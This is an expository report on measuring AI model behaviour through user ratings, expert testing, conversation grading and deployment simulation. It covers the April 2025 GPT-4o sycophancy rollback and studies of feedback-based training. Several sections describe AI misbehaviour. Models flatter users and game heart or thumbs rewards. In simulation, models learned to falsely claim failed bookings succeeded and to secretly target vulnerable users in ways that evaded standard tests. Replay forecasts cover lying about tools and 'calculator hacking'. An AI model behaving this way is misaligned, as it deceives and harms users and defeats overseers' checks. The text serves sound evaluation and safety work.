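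The study doesn't establish that distortion causes higher ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more balanced answer to the same message. People who discuss their relationships might rate more generously than programmers, although Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent across subjects. The users also chose whether to rate, and all of them used one company's chatbot. "Potential" means the grader judged that a conversation could mislead someone, which is weaker than evidence that it did. The grader came within one severity level of the human label more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

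Despite these limits, the results are a serious problem for a developer that relies on ratings. If users generally recognised and disliked this behaviour, their ratings should have been lower than average.

Comparing ratings over time is risky because the mix of conversations users rate can change even if the rating button stays the same. In the same data, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, especially from about June. Claude may have got worse, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users submit ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

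An experiment can supply the comparison that Sharma and colleagues lacked. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and the default had no special instructions. All four scored between 53 and 54 per cent on a test of general knowledge. They then gave each version questions with known answers and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer.

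About 400 people were assigned at random to the four versions. Two hundred of these people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated their conversations on a five-point scale.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Result in the rating study |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Mean satisfaction of 3.76, significantly below each of the others |
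| Default | 59.6% | Mean satisfaction of 4.41, the highest |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | No significant difference from the default |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | No significant difference from the default |

A developer who chose between these versions by satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate one. The developer would also have had no warning that the strongly agreeable version gave up nearly all its correct answers when a user objected.

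However, Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks. A model has few chances to be plainly wrong when discussing the four-day week, so we can't conclude that participants preferred false answers. The accurate version was also instructed to be brief and skip unnecessary praise. People may have disliked its manner rather than its independence. If so, a warmer version that made the same corrections might do well. The other 198 participants used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

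A rating given at the end of a conversation also can't capture effects that develop later. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people in the United States. Some participants discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that affirmed their views. Others used a neutral chatbot or one that challenged them, and a control group used none.

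Users of the affirming chatbot rated their sessions as more helpful than users of the neutral chatbot did, and they felt better after them. But over the three weeks they reported being less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They were also almost as willing to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Although they spent no less time with other people and a difference of 0.19 points is small, every session rating would have favoured the affirming chatbot, and the drawback appeared only in answers about the rest of the participants' lives.

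In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. Participants chose the affirming chatbot 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A developer that asked only which version people preferred would have missed that difference.

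### What users do notice

Some users recognise sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Many posters had become suspicious because the chatbot praised ordinary questions as brilliant. Others had tested it by asking the same question in different ways, pretending to be someone else, or comparing its answers with those of another company's chatbot. One person starting a company deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all.

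These are close to the methods that experts use, and the posters devised them without instructions or payment. Their posts are good evidence that the failure exists and a useful source of ideas for tests. They don't show how common it is, because Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, and people who never noticed the flattery didn't post about it. Some users who did notice it welcomed it, particularly those who were isolated or dealing with trauma.

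The posters used a public forum, where they could compare experiences with other users. A developer that reads only the complaints sent to it will miss such discussions.

Users can also tell a developer things that another AI model would miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer or asked for a correction. They had models revise the original answer either with or without the user's comment. A large model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the comment and 70 per cent without it. A small model did so in 53 per cent of cases with the comment and 26 per cent without it.

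Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected the cases in which only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. It picked the successful revision in only 34 per cent of the large model's cases and 54 per cent of the small model's. A developer that replaced all its user feedback with an automated judge would therefore lose information.

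The figures for real conversations are less certain than they look. An automated grader decided whether each revision had dealt with the user's comment, which favours revisions made with access to that comment. The grader agreed only weakly with human annotators on those conversations (kappa 0.24). In another 2,000 cases, the researchers inserted the mistakes themselves, so they knew the right answer. Kappa was 0.81 for these cases, and the large model's success rate rose from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent when it had a user comment. These results are more convincing, but the user comments were simulated.

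Before the test, the researchers had also discarded more than half of the real comments because they wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found a mistake. This may partly explain why *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) called such comments a noisy signal for training models. Developers can still learn a great deal from the comments if they sort them first, and a written correction can identify the problem, which a thumbs-down can't do.

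### Organised and malicious ratings

Because few people rate answers, a small group can change the result. Suppose a model gives a million answers in a week, users rate 0.6 per cent of them, and 2 per cent of the ratings are thumbs-downs. The developer receives 6,000 ratings, including 120 thumbs-downs. If 50 people agree online to give five extra thumbs-downs each, the thumbs-down rate nearly triples to 5.9 per cent.

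Such a group might want a discontinued model back, object to how the chatbot discusses politics, or want it to refuse fewer requests. A competitor could pay for the ratings. A group could also flood a model with praise, which may be harder to spot because a developer has less reason to investigate good news. The harm is greater if the developer trains the model on the group's ratings, because they then influence the answers all users receive.

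Counting one rating per account would reduce the thumbs-down rate in this example to 2.8 per cent, but it wouldn't stop someone with many accounts. Asking for ratings on randomly chosen answers gives stronger protection because a group can't volunteer to be asked. If the 50 people together received 1,000 of the million answers and the developer asked for a rating on one answer in 1,000, the group would get about one request on average.

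An unannounced A/B test also offers some protection, because if the group can't tell which version it is using, its ratings will be split about equally between the two and add noise without favouring either. The group can still target the new version if it has a recognisable style. Reports can also include forged conversations, so the developer should check each report against any record it has kept of the conversation.

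A sudden rise in complaints can come from a real fault as well as from manipulation. If a chatbot starts insulting people in one language, speakers of that language may well find each other online and complain on the same day. Their ratings would look much like those of a malicious campaign. Before discarding a cluster of complaints, the developer should read a sample of the conversations to check whether the fault is real.

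### A better report form

A thumbs-down doesn't show whether the answer was false, rude, too long or simply unwelcome. Developers should use report forms to ask users what happened, in terms users can judge, and how they know.

| Question | When to ask it | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? It refused, said something false, claimed to have done something it hadn't, agreed too readily, or something else | When the user opens the form | Separates different failures from simple dislike |
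| How do you know? I checked, I know the subject, or it just seems wrong | When the user opens the form | Tells the grader where to start |
| What should it have done? | When the user opens the form, as an optional question | Collects a written correction |
| Did you act on the answer, and would you do so again? | One or two weeks later | Picks up regret and delayed harm |
| Did anything go wrong in this conversation? | After randomly chosen conversations | Gives a rate that doesn't depend on who volunteers |

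The form should request the user's permission to include the conversation, and it should leave long written answers optional. But a shorter form may not be enough. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes four barriers to giving chatbots feedback and presents an interface built to reduce all four.

Specific questions have limits too. A form can't obtain information that users don't have, as with the spoilers in NIST's ARIA pilot.

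#### Delayed follow-up

Someone who sends a message that a chatbot wrote may regret it the next day and never return to the conversation to say so. Developers can detect this regret by asking a week later, and they should ask a random sample of users that includes people who have stopped using the model. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives an example in which dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return, so a survey of active users shows 68 per cent satisfaction when the true figure is 60 per cent.

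Follow-up questions can cause harm. The wrong person could read an email that mentions a conversation about an affair or a suicide attempt. The message should say only that the developer has a question about a recent conversation, and the user should have to sign in to see which one.

#### Random prompts to rate

The developer should choose at random which conversations to ask about. *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020) found that the feedback a voice assistant collected leaned towards satisfaction. This was partly because the assistant couldn't ask for feedback when users interrupted it and told it to stop, which they tended to do when they were dissatisfied. Feedback from a chatbot that asks only after a completed task will have the same bias. If a user leaves abruptly, the developer can ask when they next sign in, or by email.

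Users who ignore the question still leave the fault rate uncertain. Suppose a developer asks about faults in 10,000 conversations, 2,000 users answer, and 60 of them, or 3 per cent, report one. If none of the silent users had seen a fault, the true rate would be 0.6 per cent, and if all of them had, it would be 80.6 per cent. The true rate is probably far below the upper figure, but the 2,000 answers can't rule it out. The developer can narrow the range by choosing a few hundred silent users at random and trying harder to reach them, perhaps with a small payment.

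Users who have agreed in advance to give feedback do so far more often than other users. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of an AI agent for clinical genetics in which participants were told to submit feedback after each completed analysis. They submitted 96 forms for 111 conversations, whereas users of Google's coding chatbot rated about 2 per cent of theirs. A small panel like this is a useful addition to a large beta, although its members will be less typical of the public.

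Asking users for feedback on randomly chosen conversations is a poor way to find rare failures. In the beta with 50 failures in 50,000 conversations, a random 1 per cent of conversations would include half a failure on average. The developer therefore still needs a report button that is always available.

#### Measuring what users notice

Better forms and more prompts mainly affect whether people report the faults they notice. To find out how many faults people miss, a developer can recruit testers who agree to see some deliberately faulty answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues made such answers by slightly altering good ones. One change removed the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. They checked 64 altered answers to difficult questions and found that about 92 per cent were clearly wrong.

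If testers noticed 60 of 200 such mistakes, the developer could estimate that they notice 30 per cent of mistakes of that type. The real figure would probably be lower, because the warning makes testers more alert.

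## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, when users approved and experts had doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users in an A/B test had liked it, though some expert testers had reservations. The update turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days after the rollout began.

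### The changes OpenAI combined

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own.

One change in the update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

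Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. As an invented example, suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 1.2 points towards flattery. With any one change, the frank answer still scores 1.8 points higher. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.6 points higher, so training makes flattery more common.

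The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the thumbs reward was probably too easy for the model to exploit. His *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) also cites the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are always rating answers to their own prompts, while a hired labeler often rates answers to somebody else's and has less reason to enjoy the flattery.

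### The checks before launch

| Check | What it measured | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed prompts | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | They weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed | Flattering an ordinary user isn't malicious use |
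| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model | None of these measures separates a good answer from a flattering one |
| Hands-on expert testing | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's principles | Some testers felt it was slightly off | OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight |
| Launch test for sycophancy | Nothing, because OpenAI had none | None | Research on related problems was not yet part of the launch process |

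Fortune reported that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though under the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, the model was not supposed to flatter users or agree with them all the time. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too inclined to prolong conversations and praise the user.

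The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody included that discussion in the formal test reports. But if the employees are right, OpenAI overruled an objection to a specific fault and could have tested for it before launch.

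OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. Lambert is fairly sympathetic, because the company probably had about a hundred or more measurements to consider and, he notes, researchers are trained to trust numbers over a feeling. But most of those measurements had nothing to do with sycophancy, so having many of them was no reason to dismiss the testers.

### What wide release revealed

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

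Users in a small test had therefore approved a bad model, and wide use exposed its flaws within days. The difference probably came more from what users could do than from how many there were. The A/B test reduced their reactions to averages. After the release, people could post whole conversations, compare them, and invent bad ideas to see whether ChatGPT would praise them.

Wide use was much less effective against a milder version of the same fault. OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. In March he and other leaders had received many emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood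 them as no person ever had. GG had been in use for about a month before HH made the problem obvious, and it became the default again after the rollback.

The delay may have seriously harmed some users. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish that sycophancy caused the crises, but they show why releasing a model to everyone is an unacceptable way to find out whether it flatters people.

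### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and, in some cases, an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users could give feedback before release. OpenAI had already said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

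OpenAI has added the sycophancy tests. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a blog post, quotes results from the safety report for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. On fixed prompts that could elicit sycophancy, the score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent for paying users.

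The A/B result is especially useful because the April test had also compared versions on real users but not measured sycophancy. But the figures are OpenAI's own, and readers can't tell from a 69 per cent fall how often the new model still flattered people. *GPT-5s Are Alive* also raises the concern that training against obvious sycophancy may produce a subtler kind that users don't notice.

Before the April launch, OpenAI had studied emotional reliance on ChatGPT only as a research subject. By October 2025 it had a set of tests for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with its promise that a model's behaviour can block a launch, although sycophancy wasn't the reason. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published results from the kind of opt-in alpha phase it described.

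The commercial pressure to please users remained. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and had overseen the April update, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. He told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### The demand for GPT-4o's return

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of models, described complaints that GPT-5 was stiff, robotic and less personable than GPT-4o. Other users told OpenAI they felt they had lost a friend.

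These reactions are good evidence that people valued GPT-4o and that removing it without warning hurt some of them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that even users without delusions can form strong bonds with a model, and that developers should give several months' notice before removing one.

The demand for GPT-4o's return doesn't establish that it was better for its users. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. People who missed GPT-4o may have wanted its warmth, its flattery or the model they were used to, and their requests don't show which. Complaints also don't show what most users think. The loudest users in April objected to too much praise, while those in August wanted a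 more affectionate model.

Training also helps explain the attachment. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. If a developer trains a model to be preferred by users, their preference for it is mainly evidence that the training worked.

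### Why training feedback can't serve as an independent test

A test is informative only if a bad model would probably do worse on it than a good one. Suppose a developer is 80 per cent sure that an update is an improvement, and a real improvement would raise user ratings 90 per cent of the time. If the developer hasn't trained on ratings, a bad update might raise them only 20 per cent of the time. A rise in ratings would then make the developer about 95 per cent sure.

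If the developer has trained the model to earn good ratings, even a bad update might raise them 85 per cent of the time. The same rise would then increase the developer's confidence in the update only from 80 to 81 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but OpenAI was in a similar position in April 2025, having used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training and then to help judge the result.

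Testing on new users doesn't solve this problem. It would catch a model that had learned only the tastes of the people whose ratings it trained on. But if people in general rate agreeable answers highly, as later studies of ratings suggest, new users will make the same mistake as the old ones.

An independent check must be one that a model can fail even when users rate it highly. Suitable checks include questions with known answers, prompts that differ only in the user's stated opinion, and a follow-up some weeks later. Each loses some independence if the developer trains on it, so the developer should keep at least one out of training.

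### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Six months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation how badly training on user ratings could go wrong. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, and another language model generated their ratings. The researchers trained Llama towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

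In one setting, a user asked the model to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Honest reports of the error tended to get bad ratings, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

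Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning that those users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them harmfully, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy earns the most reward because the other users would have marked the same encouragement down.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, even when every user had been vulnerable. When 2 per cent of users had been vulnerable, the tests showed no difference from the original model. The likely reason is that the test prompts lacked the cues that triggered the bad behaviour.

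The attempted fixes sometimes made things worse. Adding conventional safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the test scores. In the booking setting, the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling.

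The users were simulated and the models were small. The largest, from Google's Gemma-2 family, had 27 billion parameters. The researchers also chose settings where they expected trouble. Most of the vulnerable users were described in ways that made them sound gullible, although the targeting persisted in a version without that hint. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how often that would happen with real people.

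### Later work with real users

Meta tested a similar form of training on real users of its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward from "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can add to an answer. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages received one. The researchers first trained a model to predict which answers would get hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained for hearts, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in live A/B tests.

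Han and colleagues then used the predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared the results in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
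| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart when ending a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. So the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes several times in a row to a user who was still typing. According to the study's introduction, the 28 per cent gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. A developer that looked only at hearts would have chosen the version with the most obvious faults.

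A later Meta project shows how a second measure can give warning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta used reward models to compare each version's answers with those of its predecessor. For the twelfth version, a reward model trained on users' conversations rated the new answers higher 70.7 per cent of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. In the live test, active users' engagement with the chatbot fell by 2.9 per cent. Meta now treats a large gap between the two models' results, or a win rate above 65 per cent, as a warning. But its final test is still engagement, which could rise because a model flatters people.

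The same problem arises in mental health support, where the stakes are higher. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied Ash, a chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. In simulated conversations, choosing answers using the company's full set of 26 goals produced a predicted gain in returning users. Choosing them only for how likely users were to agree with them achieved 95 per cent of that gain. But rewarding signals of this kind made simulated users write shorter messages. These users also showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to users disclosing less rather than feeling better.

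Slingshot AI screened versions with a separately trained model that predicts whether users will return, then confirmed its choice in a live A/B test. In earlier comparisons where both the model and a live test found a significant change, the model had predicted the right direction 86 per cent of the time. Because the model only predicts whether users return, the company also has to track signs of their welfare.

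These projects confirm that models trained on real users' reactions learn to exploit them. None tested for the targeted deception that Williams and colleagues found in simulation, so whether it occurs with real users is still unknown.

### A rule for conflicting signals

When experts object to a model that users like, the developer should pause the release until it has tested the behaviour the experts are worried about. Good ratings can't rule out flattery, because flattery may be the reason for them. A tester who can say only that the model feels off should still be able to trigger this pause by supplying a few conversations that seem wrong. A second expert can then compare answers from the old and new versions, without knowing which is which, and try to identify the fault.

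The test need not take long, because the developer already has conversations from both versions after an A/B test. If flattering answers had risen from 10 to 25 per cent, graders who read about 110 randomly chosen conversations from each version would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. The developer should decide before the grading how large a rise would block the release. If the test is inconclusive, the developer should hold back a model that could do serious or irreversible harm. If the possible fault is milder, it could continue testing with volunteers who know about the doubt.

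The product team should argue its case, but someone who isn't responsible for usage or revenue should make the decision and give written reasons for overruling an objection. OpenAI's promise in 2025 to block launches on qualitative evidence was an improvement, but OpenAI didn't specify in its account who would decide or how strong the evidence had to be.

Experts will sometimes be wrong, and each false alarm delays improvements for users. Suppose one objection in five identifies a real fault, the follow-up test catches 80 per cent of real faults, and each pause lasts a week. The developer would then prevent one bad release for every 6.25 weeks of delay, since 1/(0.2 × 0.8) = 6.25. That delay is worth accepting if a bad release could harm vulnerable people, but not if the worst outcome is a minor style fault, such as too many emojis. If the developer records objections and their outcomes,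 it can replace these invented figures with its own and notice if its testers object to almost everything.

Developers should also investigate when experts approve of a model but users dislike it. After GPT-5's release, the useful question was which qualities of GPT-4o people missed. A developer can restore warmth without flattery if it repeats the sycophancy tests on the warmer version. OpenAI later let users choose between personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and each needs its own test.

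## Measuring behaviour from conversation records

A developer can measure failures by examining a random sample of conversations instead of waiting for user reports. This can find faults that users didn't notice, but the accuracy of the measurement depends heavily on how often the person or model examining the conversations makes mistakes.

### From a sample to a failure rate

The developer first decides whether to count messages or whole conversations, then draws a random sample from the kind of use its claim covers. It uses only conversations that users have allowed it to study, and removes names, addresses and account numbers before anyone reads them. It then applies a grader, which for large samples is usually a language model with fixed instructions, as in Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations.

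Excluding conversations from a sample narrows the conclusions it can support. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examined 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It left out adversarial and sexually explicit conversations, and those in which the chatbot refused immediately. A developer that copied these exclusions couldn't use the sample to measure needless refusals.

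Trained people then label part of the sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studies AI systems that recommend items missing from the catalogue. It acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the grader's verdict, which biased the labels towards that verdict.

From the human labels the developer estimates the grader's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of good conversations it flags). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

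true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If a grader with 80 per cent sensitivity and a 2 per cent false-alarm rate flags 5 per cent of conversations, the corrected failure rate is 0.03/0.78, or about 3.8 per cent.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

The correction works well for common failures and badly for rare ones. The table shows what a grader would flag in a million conversations if it caught 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of good conversations.

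| True failure rate | Real failures | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

At a true failure rate of 0.01 per cent, the grader would report a rate of 0.109 per cent, about 11 times too high. If a new model doubled the true rate to 0.02 per cent, the flagged rate would rise only to 0.118 per cent, so the change would be easy to miss.

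The formula recovers the true failure rate of 0.01 per cent only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If the developer believed the false-alarm rate was 0.09 per cent, the corrected failure rate would be 0.021 per cent, about twice the true rate. If the developer believed it was 0.11 per cent, the corrected failure rate would be slightly below zero. People would have to label about 384,000 good conversations to measure the false-alarm rate even to within 0.01 percentage points.

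Impossible results like this occur in practice. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), a paper on medical screening, notes that the estimate is negative whenever the flagged rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled examples of titles missing from one film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative.

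*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative that starts with the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it for how that sample differs from the rest. For example, if people find failures in 2 per cent of a labelled sample, and the grader flags 3 per cent of that sample but 3.5 per cent of all conversations, the simplest version of the method adds the 0.5-point difference to get an estimate of 2.5 per cent. This method is more stable, but it helps little when a failure is so rare that the labelled sample contains none.

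For rare failures, it is better to have people read everything the grader flags. In the example, they would read about 1,090 conversations and confirm about 90 failures, which would take 55 hours at three minutes per conversation. A second automated grader could shorten the list, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

The ten failures the grader missed are among nearly a million unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 10,000 of those would have a 90 per cent chance of containing none of them. The developer can instead test the grader on known failures from red teaming or user reports, although these may be easier to spot than the ones it misses in practice.

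A grader can also record a problem without anyone acting on it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used generated test conversations to examine their company's agent for ordering food and drink. In one batch of 100, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automated check that decided whether a conversation had failed flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a failure rate from a check that never flags anything. In a later set of 220, the language model grading the conversations wrote notes about possible bugs in 125. Its instructions gave it no category for mistakes with the cart or the confirmation step, so it filed nearly all of those under "brand voice", and the final check didn't use its scores anyway.

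### Clio and the search for unexpected failures

A grader looks for behaviour that somebody has already described. Anthropic built Clio to find out what else is in the records. It groups similar conversations so that staff can study patterns without reading individual chats. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details, and the system clusters the summaries and discards clusters with few conversations or users. Another model then checks the cluster descriptions for private information.

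*Clio* (2024) acknowledges that identifying details could survive all these stages, and *CLIOPATRA* shows how an attacker might extract some. The privacy protection can also hide failures that safety testing needs to find. If the minimum cluster is 50 conversations, a dangerous failure that affected 30 people could disappear from the results.

### How deployment simulation works

Grading live conversations reveals a model's behaviour only after people have used it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to make a similar measurement earlier, by replaying past conversations with the new model. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. The procedure has five steps:

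1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model answer that message.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for each grader, grade the answers, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

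If a user had asked the old model about a rash and then about the dose of a cream, the new model might answer only the question about the dose, with the old model's advice about the rash as context. Nobody would learn how the user might have responded to the new answer.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method at OpenAI on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours, of which eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional reliance, and nine concerned dishonest or otherwise misaligned conduct, such as lying about what a tool had done. GPT-5 graded the answers.

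They compared the forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One used difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other assumed that each behaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 answers might have a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 answers.

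| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Knowingly presenting false information as fact | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
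| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often, a warning a developer would want before release. But it did not predict the 2.5-fold rise in encouragement of emotional reliance.

The largest error was in the forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search for information. The forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since changed the software.

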